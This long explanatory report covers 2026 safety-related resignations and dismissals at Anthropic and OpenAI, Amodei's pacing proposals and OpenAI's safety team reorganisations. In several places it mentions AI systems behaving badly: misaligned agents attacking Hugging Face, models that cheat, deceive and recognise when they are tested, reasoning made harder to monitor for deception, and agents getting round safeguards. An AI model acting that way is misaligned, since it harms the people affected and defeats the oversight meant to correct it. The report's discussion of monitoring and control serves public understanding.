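Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they no longer trusted its leaders, and set out to build a company that took the danger of AI more seriously. In 2026, two Anthropic researchers resigned and said publicly that something was wrong. Mrinank Sharma, who left in February, was vague about what it was, but Jacob Coxon, who left in September, was blunt. Several senior people still at Anthropic replied that Coxon was right.

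### What Anthropic asks of recruits, and what it lets them say

Anthropic's culture interview selects for belief in its mission, and Dario Amodei also uses recruits' beliefs to influence competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice they had heard about. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He counts this as part of the "race to the top".

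Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but argues that candidates have a reason to praise a practice they don't much care about, because Anthropic wants people who fit its culture. The rival company then gets a false impression of what attracts talent. Anthropic could misjudge its own staff in the same way, since professing belief helps candidates in its interview.

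Like OpenAI, Anthropic once used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the clauses conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had started removing them in June. It had never tied them to vested equity. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and the company would not enforce it against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

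Even with that promise, a former employee who wants to call an executive dishonest may not know whether this counts as a concern about safety. But the clauses were much less threatening than OpenAI's, and they probably never applied to Sharma or Coxon, since people who resign don't usually get severance pay.

### Mrinank Sharma leaves without naming a decision

Sharma led a research team that worked on safeguards, the measures that keep people from misusing a model. On 9 February 2026 he posted on X his farewell letter to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He hoped to study poetry after leaving.

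Sharma did not say what the pressure was, who had given in to it, or which decision he would have made differently. He may have been protecting confidential information or had no particular incident in mind. Some readers took the letter as a warning that Anthropic was breaking its promises, but it could equally have come from a tired man who wanted a different kind of life.

Anthropic thanked Sharma for his research and told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The correction was fair, since some headlines had overstated his role, but it did not address the pressure he had described, and the exchange gave outsiders no information they could check.

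### Jacob Coxon's argument

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had done similar work at OpenAI. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

He still believed that AI was dangerous. He wrote that the people building it sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted their fear in private but used milder words with the press. He complained that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed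 no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

Coxon had stopped believing in Anthropic's strategy, which assumes that if somebody is going to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a careful company should build it first. OpenAI's staff can reason the same way about their own company. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. An Anthropic employee who took safety seriously could conclude from this that slowing down had become more dangerous.

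In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, but never called it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build this kind of AI. He left the industry altogether, unlike Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for a competitor.

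The day after his posts, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

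This fits awkwardly with Coxon's claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. The best reading is that he thought it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however careful the company was. That view is coherent, but it means he was predicting that Anthropic would cut corners, not reporting that it had. His view also explains why the company's internal channel for safety complaints would have been little use to him. Employees can use it to report that Anthropic has broken its own safety policy, but he objected to what the company was doing even when it followed the policy.

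He therefore had no incident to reveal. He told Axios that models now "know when they're being tested", which the labs had already reported in their system cards. The new part was his description of his colleagues' private opinions, which they were free to contradict.

### Four months and no Anthropic shares

Coxon said he had spent four months at Anthropic, and that employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. By that account, he joined in about early May 2026. But *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a technology blog, cites a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July, and mentions critics who said he had been there for only six weeks.

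The four-month figure is more likely to be right. Coxon gave it himself, and it fits the vesting rule he described and his statement that he left two months before vesting. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, called the shorter figures lies and suspected that they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He adds in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that it was absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee, because he had worked at OpenAI for more than two years.

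If Coxon had waited until November, some of his shares would have vested about two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. He did not know the exact listing date, but people already expected the company to list that autumn. Nobody has published what the shares would have been worth. His sacrifice was real and deliberate, although he gave up shares that had not yet vested, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had risked equity he already owned.

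Coxon's finances give little reason to doubt his sincerity, though they have no bearing on whether he was right. He kept his OpenAI equity, so he might have gained from the damage he had just done to Anthropic, its main rival. But he criticised OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably have hurt both companies' valuations.

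### Colleagues reply that he is right

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied on X that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

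Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, found more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who confirmed it, though he doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity.

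Most earlier critics had either heard nothing from former colleagues or had their claims disputed by the company. paddo argued that the endorsements turned one man's claim into a disclosure, but the belief was already public. Amodei had told a conference in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The endorsements did make it much harder to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric, and in the threshold model they would have made it easier for the next person to speak.

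The agreement is also weak evidence that the danger is as great as these people think. Anthropic hires people who believe in the danger, so it is unsurprising that its staff do. Marks's remark about senior employees has at least two explanations. They may worry more because they see more, or because they joined when the company was small and attracted mainly the very worried. The people who answered Coxon also chose to do so, and a colleague who thought him alarmist had less reason to post.

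Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than the comparison suggests.

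His admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is more useful to outsiders than his estimate, because he was describing the state of work he is partly responsible for. A government deciding whether to let labs proceed would want to know that there was no plan. A company's lawyers would probably have softened such a statement shortly before a stock market listing.

Coxon and Hubinger could hold almost identical beliefs and reach opposite decisions about leaving without either being a hypocrite, because their jobs were different. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so if progress was already too fast, he could slow it a little by resigning. Hubinger's job was to make them safer, and if he had left, there would have been even less of the work he thought was lacking. Whether Hubinger should stay is still an open question, since a well-known safety team may also make the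 company's other work look more responsible.

Anthropic was less forthcoming than its staff. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. This didn't answer Coxon, because he had already agreed that Anthropic took safety seriously.

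### A planned launch and a very large audience

Some critics called the publicity coordinated, and to some extent it was. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's posts appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. paddo concluded that Coxon had given reporters the story in advance on condition that they wait. People making important announcements often do this, and it doesn't make the announcement false. Other critics tried to link him to groups that fund AI safety campaigners, but paddo found little support for those claims. Marcus rejected a claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative because it lacked real evidence.

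Marcus made a better objection, that Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies thought but was not an expert on whether AI would cause human extinction, and that journalists rarely separated the two subjects. This is true, and the same objection applies to the endorsements. Hubinger and Marks know far more than Coxon about how well alignment methods work, but neither can measure the chance of extinction.

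Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, read the whole episode as marketing. On this view, Anthropic sells its products partly by telling people how powerful and frightening they are, and Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all helped it do so within a week. Warnings can work as advertisements, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, but Coxon seems unlikely to have been part of such a plan. He gave up his stake before publicly calling the company irresponsible, and he wrote in his posts that they were not a marketing stunt.

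More than 100 million people saw the first post within days, and 169 million had seen it by 13 September. That was about 28 times the number who had seen Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Sharma's resignation had reached roughly one million people in two days. paddo attributed the first post's reach to the replies from inside the labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thought the timing mattered more, because much of the American public had turned against data centres during 2026 and was ready to think badly of AI companies.

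Lichtenberg also described what Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether the warning was true. The warning reached politicians. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though he had started it before Coxon resigned.

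### Coxon's demands and Amodei's plan

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay on slowing down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned models would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

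Amodei thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models that could cheat and deceive, and he believed an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

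He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

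| Question | Coxon, 8 September | Amodei, 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Superhuman systems that could kill everyone by the end of the decade | AI that improves itself faster than people can control it, and groups of agents that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Why do companies run the risk? | Each believes that nobody else will act responsibly | Commercial competition makes the risk worse, but a careful company can draw others into a race to the top |
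| What should happen to development? | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities | Slower improvement, while training continues |
| Who should decide? | Private companies should not start on superintelligence by themselves | Companies take the first step, then industry and governments act together |

Amodei and Coxon agree more about the danger than about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo thought that Amodei had accepted Coxon's premise but then restated the argument Coxon had resigned over, and that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing".

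That was too harsh, since Amodei had at least committed Anthropic to letting in evaluators. But he kept the assumption Coxon rejected, that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. In his November essay, Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He also says that a race to the top works better if the careful company leads, but still works to some extent if it doesn't. Mowshowitz focused on this last point, arguing that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has a weaker reason to accept the extra risk of leading.

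Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, asked why Amodei should have any special say in the matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition for money was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to list its shares. He thought the public should not let a company in that position regulate itself, even if Amodei was sincere. Coxon had made much the same point when he wrote that the final push towards superintelligence should not begin in "a private company's Slack", the messaging service its staff use.

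By the end of November Amodei had moved somewhat closer to Coxon. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that careful companies could build it safely. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that he was now asking for a law to block the training of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei's law would let companies continue until they failed a test, whereas Coxon's proposal would stop improvement first and leave the questions for later. How much the two differed in practice would depend on who set the test and how hard it was.

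### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's chief executive agreed with Coxon's criticism, as OpenAI's had with Leike's in 2024, so both are cases of absorbed dissent. But at Anthropic, several decisions did change in the three months after the resignation.

| Matter | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Next frontier model | Pretraining will start in January 2027, not November 2026 |
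| Staff | Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from improving models to projects such as alignment |
| Using a new model to help build later ones | Anthropic will wait 14 days first |
| Building more capable models | Anthropic still intends to |
| Stock market listing | It went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion |
| Control over the pace | It stays with the company unless Congress acts |

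On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, which would last at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company would use the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that the delay did not affect models already on sale. The delay described in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) is short, but it covers what the company does with models internally, which was the main worry of those who signed the July letter.

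These are small steps for a company whose chief executive had warned in September that misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, although a larger share of the researchers and engineers who train its models. Six weeks is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thought researchers could use. But the company attached a date and a number to its promises, so employees can tell whether it keeps them. The OpenAI staff waiting for 20% of their company's computing power were never promised anything so definite.

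The delay doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much either. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought a safer company was worth more, or may have expected worse. In the culture interview, by contrast, the candidate has to imagine that the stock has gone to zero. This episode did little to test whether Anthropic would lose a great deal of money for safety.

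It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei's remark to CNN shows he had paid attention, and his first essay came only four days after the resignation. But he based the essay on the Hugging Face attack and the speed of progress. The heads of several other companies supported it within hours, which suggests he had prepared it earlier. Anthropic had also said before Coxon resigned that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

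Outside pressure also continued through the autumn. The day before the listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement to draw attention to the risks Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. Coxon probably made it more awkward for Anthropic to do nothing, but the company had enough other reasons to act that it might have made the same decisions without him.

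There is no public report that Anthropic dismissed or demoted Hubinger, Marks or Benton for their replies. This is to the company's credit, and it contrasts with Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru. But all three had said things that Amodei was willing to agree with publicly within a week. In the replies that made the news, they confirmed Coxon's account of the danger without endorsing his suggestion of a temporary ban. Anthropic's response to an alignment lead who publicly urged it to cancel the January training run would be a much better test of how much dissent it tolerates.

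The embedded evaluators may inform outsiders more than any of these replies do. An evaluator who can see how Anthropic trains its models but doesn't work there has less to lose by speaking than an employee does. But the arrangement is voluntary, and how much the public learns from it will depend on what the company lets the evaluators publish.

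## OpenAI from late 2024 to 2026: safety teams reorganised, three researchers dismissed

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them had been the company's technical contact for an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

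By then OpenAI had spent two years closing or rearranging the teams that studied the dangers of its models. Reorganisations attract less attention than dismissals, and often nobody loses a job, but they can change who hears a researcher's doubts and whether that person can delay a launch.

### Four reorganisations

After the Superalignment team ended in May 2024, OpenAI still had a team called AGI Readiness, which considered how the company and society should prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned that October after more than six years, and OpenAI closed the team. In his farewell essay he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

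Around the same time, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as Superalignment's successor, but its work was rather different and included explaining the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after 16 months, and made Achiam its "chief futurist", but he had left by August.

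In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left. His teams had worked on aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. He made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so safety work was harder to coordinate than ever.

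OpenAI disputes the fourth change, the reported disbanding of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, soon after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, and had divided its work among existing teams. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement that The Next Web added to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

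In both versions, several senior specialists, divided by subject, are responsible for the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The versions differ mostly on whether that still counts as a team. If the team still existed, it had changed a good deal. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved after about five months to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

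| Team | Its work | What happened | Its leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Preparing the company and society for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Partly, explaining the mission to staff and the public | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then left |
| Safety systems | Aligning models and testing for dangerous abilities | OpenAI merged it with research in July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left |
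| Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Dylan Scandinaro moved to another job |

Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, a fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its list of departures also includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

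Twelve executives left OpenAI between January and mid-August 2026, by Business Insider's count, but not all of them can be counted as doubters, since several had commercial jobs. The Next Web reported no complaint about safety from Heidecke, and Chen thanked him for his work, so his departure is weak evidence that he had lost faith in the mission. Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader, repeated his complaint about "shiny products" to the Financial Times, but he had left two years earlier and worked for a competitor.

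### Should safety staff work inside research teams?

Chen wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

This is a serious argument. A specialist in biological risks who works beside the people training a model may see a worrying result halfway through training, when the team can still change the data. On a separate team that tests finished models, she may find the same problem only a few days before the launch, when fixing it would take far more work and everyone else wants to release the model. The people building the models may also never read a separate team's warnings.

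Critics of OpenAI's merger argue that a safety team under a research leader is less independent and less able to delay or block a product. A safety researcher inside a research team reports to a manager who also has a model to deliver. Banks usually keep the people who measure risk apart from the traders who take it, for much the same reason.

Dividing the work by subject also creates a risk that each specialist might approve a model that falls just short of the danger levels for both hacking and improving itself. The combination may make the model more dangerous than either result suggests. By OpenAI's account, Jain could notice this because all the specialists report to her. But under the July arrangement she reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

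OpenAI's own record partly supports each side. In early August, just after the reported break-up of Preparedness, the company slowed its next model because its hacking ability had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. Evidently someone in the new structure could still slow a model down, but OpenAI has not said who.

The earlier structure had not worked especially well either. According to the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter, which *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes. Keeping safety separate from research therefore did not ensure that executives acted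 on a warning. But they cited the launch schedule, which critics expect to count for more when one person runs both research and safety.

Spreading safety staff across teams may also make them quieter, because in the threshold model people speak up only after they notice that others have. Ten worried researchers who could hear one another in a single team may each think they are alone when spread across ten teams. Nobody has tested this at OpenAI, and spreading them out could have the opposite effect, since each could win over engineers whom a separate safety team would never meet.

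### Limits on publishing, and resignations over advertising and the military

Researchers can inform outsiders about risks by publishing their work, without resigning or leaking. Two of the people who left OpenAI said publishing had become harder.

Brundage said OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He still believed that AGI was coming and that preparing for it was urgent, but he wanted to do that work with fewer constraints. He also thought people often dismissed such warnings "as hype when they come from industry". He later founded a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of frontier labs.

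Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that his team was moving away from real research and "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", according to Windows Central, which cited a report by WIRED. He and at least one other researcher left with concerns that OpenAI had become too guarded about research that showed AI in a bad light or drew attention to economic harm.

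Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it also put AI into the world, so it had to act on difficult problems as well as write about them. A company that discovers its product may destroy jobs should act, but acting rarely requires publishing less, and other people can help only if they know about the problem.

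Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a lab's economists complete ten studies of AI and employment, of which five find gains and five find losses. If managers approve all five favourable papers and only one of the others, five of the six published studies will show gains. Outsiders can't tell how skewed OpenAI's published research is, because neither Brundage nor Cunningham is known to have listed the papers the company held back. Google's extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" caused the same problem in 2020.

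Other staff left in 2026 over OpenAI's business decisions. Researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon.

The Wall Street Journal also reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Nothing published shows that OpenAI dismissed her because of her opposition to the plan.

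### The search for a leak

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that worked with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine OpenAI's internal records of the attack. Wang was a programme manager. In a letter after their dismissal, the three credited her with coining "pacing", the key word of the July statement.

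The three researchers had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny, according to the Wall Street Journal. They were not doubters as Jacob Coxon was at Anthropic. Nothing they have said suggests that they had stopped believing in OpenAI's mission, or even its strategy, before it dismissed them.

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning steps harder for people to see. Developers check these steps for signs of deception. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

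Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of what followed. In September OpenAI's security team called the three researchers to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who then worked at Redwood, reportedly in messages set to disappear. OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its model designs.

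The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. At first it alleged only that three people had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The Journal did not identify the organisation, and it later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

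### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, one of them its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied telling The Information about Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also urged OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and to let its safety researchers talk freely with those elsewhere.

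Each of them described the dismissal on X. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said OpenAI had complained in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and the letter described how he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

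Wang said OpenAI had given her a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff the day before the letter appeared on X. In the memo, the leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

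| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle information? | Yes, more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company |
| Did it matter that Korbak talked to METR? | OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation | Korbak says OpenAI gave this as the only reason |
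| Who told The Information about Astra? | OpenAI investigated a suspected leak but has not shown publicly who was responsible | They deny that they did |
| Did the dismissals have to do with safety? | No | Balesni says they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests |

### What the public evidence supports

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without knowing what the messages contained and which rules they broke. METR could have described its own dealings with Korbak, but it declined to comment.

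The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who value their privacy also use them for innocent conversations. Ilya Sutskever used a disappearing email in 2023 to prevent a leak. Still, an employer that finds such messages can't check what its staff said, and OpenAI had particular reason to be nervous because police had arrested one of its engineers only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

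Greenblatt worked at Redwood, and OpenAI had let Redwood and METR look at internal records, so it must have expected Korbak to discuss some sensitive matters with outside researchers. That permission would not have covered Astra's design. The dispute may therefore be about the limits of the permission, and two honest people could easily disagree about those if nobody had written them down.

OpenAI's statements are also a little hard to reconcile. It did not tie the dismissals to METR in its comments to Fortune, but NPR paraphrased it as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that some of the alleged mishandling occurred in that work, which gives Korbak's account some support.

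METR's investigation was already a sensitive subject. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that cited a New York Times report that the company had set the investigation's terms and given the investigators data on only one week of the agents' activity. An employee who wanted the investigators to see more could have annoyed his managers, but there is no evidence that Korbak gave METR anything outside those terms.

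The three explanations could all be true, since OpenAI may have found a different breach by each person. But if security staff examine the phones and email of people who often talk to outside safety groups, they will probably find some broken rules, as they might with any busy employee. The public doesn't know how many other people OpenAI investigated, or how it handled any similar breaches it found.

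The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible even if OpenAI was entirely justified, though the researchers have an interest in saying so and no staff survey exists to confirm it. An engineer who knows that a colleague was dismissed for sending out a design document can avoid sending one. If she knows only that he breached the company's trust after talking to an evaluator, her safest course is to talk to evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, but Balesni had publicly invited it to send the researchers its specific concerns in writing, which it could have done without publishing anything.

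OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner after he shared a document with outside researchers. This time it also endorsed the recommendations of the people it had dismissed, which makes this an unusually clear case of absorbed dissent. OpenAI could still show that its endorsement was sincere by giving METR and other evaluators the access requested in the letter.

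On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", though this has not been established.

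The researchers lost their jobs and had to defend their reputations in public. How much equity they lost is not publicly known. Outsiders got little new safety information from them directly, because they wrote about policies and their own treatment rather than test results. But the dispute drew more attention to The Information's reporting on Astra and to the earlier warnings about monitoring. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left those warnings out when it replied to a previous letter from Casar in August.

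On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring systems, when run on a replay of the Hugging Face attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This result is useful, but it is much easier to design a system to catch a known attack than to catch the next one.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led work on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left, after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals. No report has linked his exit to the dismissals.

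Robinson argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He also thought the company relied on fixing problems as they appeared, and that this was bound to fail once AI agents could act by themselves.

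Small risks add up over repeated launches. If each launch had a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, to use an invented figure, a company would have about a 22% chance of at least one incident in 12 launches, and about 64% in 50. A company can lower the risk per launch by learning from its mistakes, but only if it can recover from them. A chatbot that gives a bad answer does limited harm before someone corrects it, but Robinson asked readers to imagine agents that behave like gangs of extortionists, never sleep, and lock hospitals out of their own computers.

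Robinson's main example was the Hugging Face attack, which he considered typical of the industry. The attack was already public, so the example added no new facts. His judgment of the culture is more valuable, because he had worked on a dozen safety reports and could see how much time the company allowed for them. But another employee might have found the same schedule adequate.

Robinson wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. If a dangerous action gets past each of three safeguards one time in a hundred, and the safeguards fail independently, it will get past all three only one time in a million. The calculation fails if a single cause, such as a rushed launch, weakens all three at once, or if an AI agent deliberately looks for a way around them. This is presumably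 why he thought new laws and rules would not be enough, and the field also needed a new science of controlling such agents.

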